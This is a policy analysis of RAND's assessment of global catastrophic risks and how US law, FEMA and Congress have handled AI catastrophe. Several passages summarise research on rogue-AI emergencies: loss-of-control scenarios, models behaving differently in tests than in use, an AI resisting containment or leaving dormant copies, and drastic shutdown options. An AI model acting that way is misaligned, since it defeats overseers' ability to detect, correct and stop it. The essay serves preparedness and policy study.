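Romanosky and colleagues advise decision-makers to concentrate on measures that don't need the federal government. They suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and "safe harbors", which would protect researchers from legal trouble when they look for dangerous flaws. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 state bills on AI in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024, and almost 150 that became law. These bills cover subjects from deepfakes and biased decisions to rogue AI, so the total is a poor measure of how much attention states pay to catastrophe.

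### The five recommendations

Willis and colleagues addressed their recommendations to "the United States and other countries" and wrote them for all six hazards together:

| Recommendation | What it means for AI |
|---|---|
| Use comprehensive risk assessments when managing these risks | Applies to AI, as to every hazard |
| Fund a coordinated federal research programme | Applies strongly, since the evidence on AI is so thin |
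| Make plans where the evidence is adequate | Mostly leaves AI out |
| Expand international dialogue and collaboration | Names the risks from AGI |
| Adapt planning to uncertainties that research can't remove | Names AI, with extreme climate change and intentional pandemics |

The research recommendation is sensible but too vague for an official to know what to fund. RAND doesn't propose a budget, a lead agency or a list of questions about AI. Its first step is to bring many disciplines and sectors together to decide what to study.

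Willis and colleagues want countries to share what they learn about emerging threats and to consider using existing international bodies before creating new ones. Chatham House, a British think tank, gives the example of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. The board already has arrangements for crises and could extend them to financial shocks caused by AI without waiting for governments to negotiate a treaty.

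AI got so little practical advice because RAND's chart puts it among the hazards with poor evidence. For those hazards, the third recommendation is to test strategies against many scenarios and choose ones that work reasonably well in all of them, instead of looking for the best strategy for the most likely future.

### An example of planning without odds

Suppose that the pumps fail at water plants in several states, all of which use AI control software. The cause might be a faulty update, human hackers or AI agents that nobody controls. A planner can't say how likely each cause is but can estimate how many days each plan would take to restore the water. The figures here are invented to show the method:

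| Plan | Faulty update | Hackers | Uncontrolled AI agents | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reload the last working software | 1 | 14 | 30 | 21 |
| Cut the plants off from the internet | 12 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| Send crews to run the pumps by hand | 5 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Reload, then send crews after one day if that fails | 1 | 7 | 10 | 3 |

Regret is the number of extra days people wait because the planner didn't choose the best plan for what happened. If hackers were responsible, reloading the software would take 14 days and cutting the connection would take 4, so the regret from reloading would be 10 days.

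Reloading is the best plan if the planner is sure that the update was faulty, but a terrible one if AI agents are responsible. Sending crews is always close to the best plan. The last plan does even better because the planner adjusts it as new information arrives, a practice RAND also recommends. The planner can choose it without estimating the probability of rogue AI.

The method can't protect against a scenario nobody thought of. For example, if attackers physically wrecked the pumps, none of the four plans would work. But someone might think of that during an exercise, and the planner could then order spare pumps.

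Smith and colleagues ran this kind of exercise, in which players advised the President during a cyberattack by rogue AI. Many of the players wanted secure communications and backup systems for infrastructure, which would help in any large cyberattack. They also wanted a plan written beforehand for finding compromised machines and shutting them down.

### Were the blanks justified?

The Act requires a strategy for protecting civilians, but the assessment gives FEMA's planners almost nothing to put in it about AI. Kalra and Lathrop explain that the "many undefined pathways" to an AI catastrophe make it impractical, and perhaps infeasible, to review how society might recover. They don't explain why they left the severity row blank.

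Their explanation works for some outcomes, such as AI systems taking permanent control, which would make recovery impossible by definition. A gradual loss of control is hard to plan for in a different way, because somebody has to activate an emergency plan at a particular moment. Benjamin Boudreaux, who also worked on the assessment, has since modelled with Alvin Moon how AI could erode people's ability to make their own choices. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment when we lose it".

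But the explanation doesn't work for the dangers that take up most of the AI chapter. If AI mainly makes other catastrophes worse, the response to those catastrophes is also a response to AI. Under pandemics, RAND lists faster development of medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, which would also be needed against a virus designed with AI's help. For nuclear war, it lists stockpiles of food and medicine and arrangements to keep the government running. The spare transformers in its solar storm example would be just as useful after an AI-assisted attack on the grid. Kalra and Lathrop could have filled both rows with measures from elsewhere in the report.

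RAND wasn't strict about what it included in the other columns, either. As a way to reduce the severity of a supereruption, it lists containing the erupted material with "stratospheric tents or sky bots", which it describes as theoretical and untested.

The blanks also conflict with RAND's recommendations. The AI chapter omits response and recovery because of uncertainty, yet the final chapter recommends planning for AI with a wide range of scenarios for the same reason. Willis and colleagues add there that civil defence and a more resilient society would help with "many—possibly all" of the risks. The final chapter has the better argument, and RAND should have used "not applicable" only for outcomes from which nobody could recover.

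### Planning for an AI that is still running

Copying the plans for other hazards would not have been enough, because a pandemic plan doesn't cover how to stop an AI system that is still causing harm. Some researchers had begun to work on this before RAND published its report. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (July 2024), by Wasil and colleagues, drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts routinely prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. One of its three scenarios was loss of control of an AI system.

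RAND Europe, RAND's European arm, took up the same problem a year later. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, divide the work into detecting an incident, escalating it to the people who can act, and containing it. They found gaps at each stage:

- **Detection:** Experts don't agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or what the best warning signs are. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use.
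- **Escalation:** Nobody has set a clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment:** Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

These gaps support Kalra and Lathrop's view that the subject is poorly understood, but Somani and colleagues propose ways to fill them. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. They also want developers to write and practise escalation procedures, and governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents.

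Kalra seems to agree that planning is worthwhile, having co-written the 2025 RAND paper *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started* with Boudreaux, Vermeer and Horton. That paper is hard to reconcile with calling response "inapplicable to AI risks", though it needn't mean a change of mind about how likely a takeover is, since people can sensibly plan for unlikely events.

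Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates scenarios in which regaining control would be impossible from those in which it would be extremely costly but possible, a distinction that would have helped the assessment. A response plan is pointless for the first kind, where all the effort has to go into prevention, but necessary for the second. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt trading on stock exchanges. If an AI is deliberately resisting, people would take increasingly drastic steps, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and finally power supplies. They would then have to remove the AI completely before reconnecting anything, because it might have left dormant copies.

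The assessment offered no options for responding to an AI that was already out of control. A year later, RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) compared the risks and trade-offs of three extreme measures against an AI that has spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, sending specialised AI tools after the rogue AI, and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area. Studying these measures doesn't show that they would work.

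All these drastic measures would themselves be disasters. Cutting the power to stop an AI would also cut it to hospitals, water pumps and food suppliers, and looking after people in those conditions is FEMA's job. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the population can get through it, so food reserves and backup power would make containment more credible. FEMA could make these preparations without understanding how the AI works. Gruetzemacher also claims that they might deter a hostile AI, which is much more speculative. The framework also leaves out how to detect an incident and confirm what is happening, though Gruetzemacher calls both steps crucial and very challenging.

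Some governments are already preparing for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI crisis. The Future Society finds that no US federal plan covers what to do when an AI system "crosses a dangerous capability threshold".

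## Did the assessment make AI catastrophe a legitimate subject for government?

The assessment made AI catastrophe a legitimate subject for government only to a small extent. The US government was already working on AI catastrophe when RAND published the assessment in October 2024, and two AI bills drafted since then use their own definitions of the danger. The Act does give DHS a lasting legal duty that can cover AI, but there is no public sign that DHS or FEMA has done the planning it requires, or that any official has acted differently because of RAND's findings.

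"Legitimate" can mean three things here. A subject has legal standing if a statute requires officials to deal with it. It has scientific standing if respected researchers treat it as a question that evidence could answer. It has political standing if officials commit time or money to it, or risk their reputations on it. These don't always go together, since an agency can neglect a legal duty and politicians can act on a fear that nobody has studied.

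### A duty in law

The Act brought AI catastrophe into federal law, and RAND's report created no new duties. The Act's coverage of AI depends on how DHS interprets the phrase "emerging technologies", and a future Secretary could interpret it differently.

A statute has a big advantage over most federal policy on AI because it survives a change of president. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI went much further than the Act but lasted only until President Trump took office. The Act is still in force and requires the head of DHS to send Congress another report in December 2033.

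The duty is hard to enforce, though. Courts have generally declined to act on overdue reports to Congress, so the committees expecting the report would have to complain. Under the U.S. Code, those are the Senate committees on homeland security and on the armed services, and the House committees on transportation and infrastructure and on the armed services. Bills about AI safety often go to other committees, so the members who write AI law may not be the ones who would receive a report on AI catastrophe. For example, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, went to the commerce committee.

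The Act has also lost most of its champions. Portman retired from the Senate eleven days after Biden signed it, Green resigned from the House in July 2025, and Peters decided not to run again in 2026. The list of officials whom DHS must involve still includes the head of USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration dismantled in 2025.

### What DHS and FEMA have done since

The assessment was supposed to be the start of a longer process. This is how far that process seems to have got by December 2026:

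| Step in the Act | Deadline | Public evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the risks | 23 December 2023 | RAND's assessment, which came ten months late and is not the Secretary's own report |
| Strategy for protecting civilians, added to federal emergency plans | None | None known |
| National exercise to test the strategy | One year after the strategy | None known |
| Recommendations to Congress | None | None known |
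| Report to Congress on the exercise | One year after the exercise | None known |

This doesn't prove that DHS has ignored the law, since it could have sent Congress recommendations without publishing them, or it could be partway through a draft. But FEMA has published similar additions to its plans before, including ones on long power outages and biological incidents, so a finished strategy would probably be public.

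DHS may be late with only the first report. Because the strategy has no deadline, DHS could leave the other four steps undone for years without missing a legal deadline. The recommendations can also wait, since the U.S. Code lets the Secretary include them in the report on the exercise.

FEMA's future has been uncertain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), President Trump has suggested dissolving the agency in its current form and wants the states to take on more of its work. In May 2026, a council he set up to review FEMA proposed significant changes to the agency's grants. Bills introduced in Congress range from making FEMA a cabinet-level agency to abolishing it. Staff who don't know whether their agency will survive have little reason to start planning for the collapse of civilisation, but the Act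 had been law for two years before any of this began.

### Would an AI disaster be FEMA's job?

Most of FEMA's best-known work comes under the Stafford Act, which lets the President declare an emergency or a major disaster. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law covers natural disasters, as well as fires, floods and explosions whatever their cause. An explosion at a chemical plant caused by an AI system would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a cyberattack that shut off the water in ten cities would. But presidents have some discretion in applying the law, and the COVID-19 pandemic qualified in 2020.

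FEMA also helps with incidents outside the Stafford Act when the President or the Secretary of Homeland Security asks it to. It did so eleven times in 2022 and 2023.

A useful precedent dates from 1978, just before FEMA opened, when people in the Love Canal neighbourhood of New York State found chemical waste leaking into their gardens and basements from an old dump under their homes. President Carter declared an emergency, and did so again in 1980 when thousands of Cuban refugees arrived in Florida by boat. Both decisions were controversial because neither event was a natural disaster. An official from the government's audit office told the Senate that the law was "not entirely clear" about such cases.

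Carter acted first, and people argued about the law later. An AI emergency would probably reach FEMA the same way, whether or not RAND had written about AI. A plan made beforehand would affect how well FEMA coped, and the missing strategy was supposed to provide one.

### Do the newer AI bills build on the Act?

If the Act had shaped how Congress thinks about AI, its definitions ought to turn up in later bills. They don't appear in the two bills compared here:

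| | The Act (2022) | Senate bill (2025) | House draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lead department | Homeland Security | Energy | Commerce |
| Scale of harm | Civilisation harmed or set back "at the global scale", or human extinction | Includes "existential threats to humanity" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | A subject for government testing | One of three routes to catastrophe |
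| Duties on AI developers | None | Take part in federal testing | Transparency rules and outside audits |

The U.S. Senate bill would make developers of advanced AI hand over whatever the government needed to test their systems, including code and training data. Anyone who released a system without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The tests would help Congress judge whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to propose a permanent system of oversight, and then update the proposal at least once a year. The Department of Energy would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

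Kalra and Lathrop found little evidence about AI takeover for RAND's assessment and left it as a thought exercise. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal instead want to make the government collect the evidence. Their bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" and "scheming behavior" so that testers know what to look for.

The other bill is a discussion draft from June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for much smaller events than the Act does. Its threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, compared with 10 million deaths in the United Nations paper that RAND discusses. The harm must also result from a model doing one of three things: giving someone help they couldn't find publicly with a weapon of mass destruction; carrying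 out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

A low threshold makes sense in a law that regulates companies, because an auditor can ask whether a particular model might help to kill 50 people. A rule against setting back civilisation would be much harder to enforce. But the two laws would use nearly the same word for very different things, and someone who hears that Congress is working on "catastrophic" AI risk could easily think it means the kind of disaster RAND studied.

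The House draft closely follows the wording of a California law on advanced AI from September 2025, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion and the same three routes. The drafters seem to have taken their language from that law rather than from the Act.

One part of the House draft does resemble RAND's concept of net risk. It treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If Congress passed this test, someone would have to make at least rough estimates of a kind that Willis and colleagues thought the evidence was too poor to support.

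Neither bill gives DHS the lead. Under the House draft, the Commerce Department would consult the Secretary of Homeland Security, among other officials, when setting up a centre for AI standards. The Act treats catastrophe as a matter for emergency managers, whatever the cause, but these bills treat AI catastrophe as something to prevent by testing the technology, and so rely on departments with scientists and laboratories.

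### Who has used the assessment?

In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published its guide to AI and global risk for policymakers. None of the guide's fourteen endnotes cites the Act or the assessment, although the organisation had supported the Act in 2022 and so was more likely than most to remember it. This suggests that neither is a standard reference on the subject.

The guide also handles disagreement better than RAND's AI chapter. It describes three views of AI: that it is mostly hype, that it is a powerful but normal technology, and that it could become superintelligent. It then suggests questions for policymakers to ask anyone who proposes a policy, such as what evidence would change that person's mind and whether the evidence will arrive before it is too late to act. The second question also applies to RAND's report, which recommends more research on AI without considering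 how long the government can safely wait for it.

Some members of Congress write as though no federal work on the subject existed. The office of Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, argues in *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* that "virtually nothing is currently being done to address truly catastrophic risks", though he was criticising the AI industry's research in particular. To sum up the danger, his office cites the title of a 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which was always likely to get more attention than a dry report for emergency managers.

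RAND didn't do much to draw attention to the AI findings either. In the newsletter announcing the report, RAND wrote that uncertainties about AI made it hard to determine how the risk was changing, but it didn't mention takeover or the 30-year finding. RAND sent the newsletter five days before the 2024 presidential election, and three months later the officials who had commissioned the report were working under new leadership.

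Scholars of catastrophic risk have noticed the assessment, mainly as one of the few attempts to survey their field. It probably did more for AI's standing in research than in politics, by showing that a large, mainstream institution could assess AI using the same questions as for volcanoes and nuclear weapons. But RAND was already studying AI and security in another division, and has since done far more adventurous work than the AI chapter. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology features a September 2026 paper on what the United States should do about superintelligence, which, according to the paper, a growing number of experts believe is possible. Two years earlier, the assessment had put the idea of a superintelligent AI taking over among the "thought exercises". That chapter seems unlikely to have encouraged the later work.

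### What government was doing before October 2024

A simple test of whether the assessment gave AI catastrophe its political standing is to look at what had happened before it came out:

- **November 2022:** The State Department commissions a report on the dangers of advanced AI from a company called Gladstone AI.
- **March 2023:** RAND's president testifies to the Senate about AI and national security.
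- **May 2023:** Hundreds of AI experts and other well-known people sign a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- **September 2023:** A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on AI and other advanced technologies.
- **October 2023:** Biden signs the executive order on AI.
- **November 2023:** Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
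- **March 2024:** The Gladstone report becomes public.

The extinction statement was one sentence and contained no evidence, but its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. After it was published, a politician could raise the subject without sounding eccentric. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in her annual address that September. In October Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in a speech that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he thought this unlikely.

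Biden's executive order went further and brought the idea into federal policy. Its definition of the most powerful models included models that could evade human control through deception. That was a year before Kalra and Lathrop wrote that takeover scenarios belonged to "philosophical AI circles". The order also required DHS to study how AI might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and DHS published a report on this in 2024. So the department was already studying one kind of AI catastrophe independently of the Act.

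Think tanks had also taken up the subject. In June, four months before the assessment, CNAS (2024) published a guide for national security professionals on catastrophic AI risks. CNAS argued that these risks deserved attention sooner than existential risks from AI because they were more likely.

Willis and colleagues more or less acknowledge that the subject was already established. Kalra and Lathrop begin the pages on AI takeover by saying that "no report on the catastrophic risks of AI would be complete without" discussing it. They evidently covered takeover because their readers would expect it.

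The Act has a somewhat better claim than the assessment, since it became law before almost everything on this list. But senators don't seem to have thought of it as a law about AI. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI* transcribes Mitt Romney's remarks at the September 2023 hearing. Romney, a Utah Republican, said AI posed "enormous risks to humanity at large" and that he was more terrified than hopeful about it. He wanted to know which part of government should be in charge and asked, "Should we task this with Homeland Security?", but worried that the department already had too much to do.

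Congress had given DHS part of that job nine months earlier, in a bill that went through the parent committee of Romney's subcommittee. Romney, who sat on that committee and was frightened of AI, didn't mention it in his opening statement or his questions, so the Act can't have done much to put AI on the agenda.

Officials have kept acting on AI since the assessment, but by other means. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) calls Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI innovation and security, a significant shift in the federal government's approach. One of the organisation's new fellows plans to work on adding independent assessments to the order.

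### How two other official reports compare

RAND's assessment was one of at least three reports on AI catastrophe that governments asked outsiders to write in these years. The Gladstone report and the International AI Safety Report were two others.

Gladstone AI is a small American company that briefs government employees on AI. The State Department hired it a month before the Act became law, under a $250,000 contract. For *Defense in Depth*, the company spoke to more than 200 people in government, research and AI companies. It concluded that advanced AI might be uncontrollable if developers kept using existing methods, and that the worst outcome could be human extinction. It called for a new federal agency and legal limits on the computing power that companies could use to train a model, but Congress has adopted neither.

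Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD have nominated members of its advisory panel. The first full edition, published in January 2025, found that existing AI systems couldn't bring about a loss of control. It also found that experts disagreed widely about whether this could happen in the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but too serious to ignore. The 2026 edition again found that existing systems weren't capable enough, but that they were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without help.

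| | RAND's assessment | Gladstone report | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | DHS and FEMA, because of the Act | The State Department | Governments at the Bletchley summit |
| Scope | Six hazards | Advanced AI | General-purpose AI |
| Official government policy | No | No | No |
| Loss of control | No compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years | Possible if developers keep to existing methods, and could end in extinction | Beyond existing systems; experts disagree about the future |
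| Policy advice | Mostly general | Detailed and drastic | None |

Of the three reports, only RAND's assessment stems from a statute. Gladstone's is the most alarming and the hardest to check, because it relies heavily on private conversations, and people who worry about AI were probably more eager to talk. The international report has the strongest scientific standing because many experts with different views contributed to it.

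RAND and the international panel differ mainly in how they assess the future. RAND gave a single verdict covering 30 years, while the panel looked only a few years ahead and described how far experts disagreed. Congress would have learned more from the panel's approach, even though it leaves the question unsettled.

### Was RAND committed to the idea beforehand?

Some critics think RAND took AI catastrophe seriously because of its leaders and funders. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of work on existential risk, and that RAND staff had helped write parts of Biden's executive order. Politico also noted that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and a senior researcher, Jeff Alstott, had links to the effective altruism movement.

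RAND replied that its staff had given technical advice on the order because the White House had asked for it. RAND also has general rules on conflicts of interest. According to a footnote in Matheny's March 2023 testimony, it screens projects, trains staff, requires them to disclose conflicts, and publishes the names of those who fund its research. These rules would catch a researcher who owned shares in an AI company, but they wouldn't do much about the critics' concern, which was a sincere belief that many colleagues share.

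The testimony offers the critics little support. Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, told senators that the country was unprepared for new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons made with AI's help. His eight proposals included better biological defences and tracking the powerful computers that AI needs. He said nothing about extinction or machines taking over, though he had published on human extinction years before. He also didn't mention that the committee he was addressing had approved the Act less than a year earlier.

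Politico had a stronger case about the executive order. At Romney's hearing, Alstott urged the government to take six steps, starting with a new requirement for computing clusters large enough to train powerful AI. The executive order, issued about six weeks later, required companies to report such clusters. The advice may have been good, and others were suggesting similar things. But the episode shows that RAND influenced AI policy mostly through its experts talking to officials, which had already happened by the time the assessment appeared.

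Some of these people, including Matheny, have links to the assessment. Willis and colleagues thank Alstott and Greg McKelvey, who later co-wrote RAND's more alarming paper on AI and biological weapons, for introducing them to other scholars. They also thank Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who was then working with DHS, and several other officials.

But the assessment did little to sound the alarm about AI, if that was what RAND's leaders wanted. Its AI chapter casts doubt on an AI takeover, and Kalra had said publicly that other dangers worried her more. The choice to include AI also seems to have come from DHS and FEMA, not from RAND.

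The 2024 assessment's chapter on AI is sceptical, so the complaint that RAND exaggerated the danger doesn't fit what RAND wrote there. RAND's other work on AI needs to be judged on its own evidence.

### What the assessment did add

The best argument for the assessment's importance is its audience. FEMA has planned for "all hazards" since 1979, when President Carter gave it responsibility for both ordinary disasters and civil defence. This approach focuses more on what people will need, such as water or shelter, than on why they lack it, so planners can add a new hazard without a new agency or law.

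RAND listed AI beside nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk. A FEMA planner who wants to include an AI failure in an exercise can now cite a report that their own department paid for. Willis and colleagues also thank six people at FEMA for advice on the government's most pressing questions about the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. So at least a few emergency managers spent working hours on questions that most of their colleagues had probably never had to consider. This gives AI catastrophe a modest political standing, which could matter more if DHS ever writes the strategy.

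Including AI on the list of hazards did less to make AI catastrophe a legitimate subject for government than it seems, because the Act didn't name AI and RAND's report isn't official policy. Listing a hazard can also make it look less legitimate if the accompanying text is dismissive.

This has already happened with climate change. In his article for The Honest Broker, Roger Pielke Jr. quoted the climate chapter's remark that activists' concerns "are not necessarily grounded in objective assessment" of the risks. The quotation is accurate, but he presented the report as the government's own, so a reader would think the government had made that judgment.

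Someone could do the same with AI, though neither supporters nor opponents of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill seem to have done so yet. An opponent could tell the Senate that a study ordered by Congress had found "no compelling evidence" of a takeover, and leave out that RAND was describing a lack of evidence in 2024 and that it has since published plans for responding to a rogue AI. A supporter could quote the summary, which lists human disempowerment among the possible consequences of AI.
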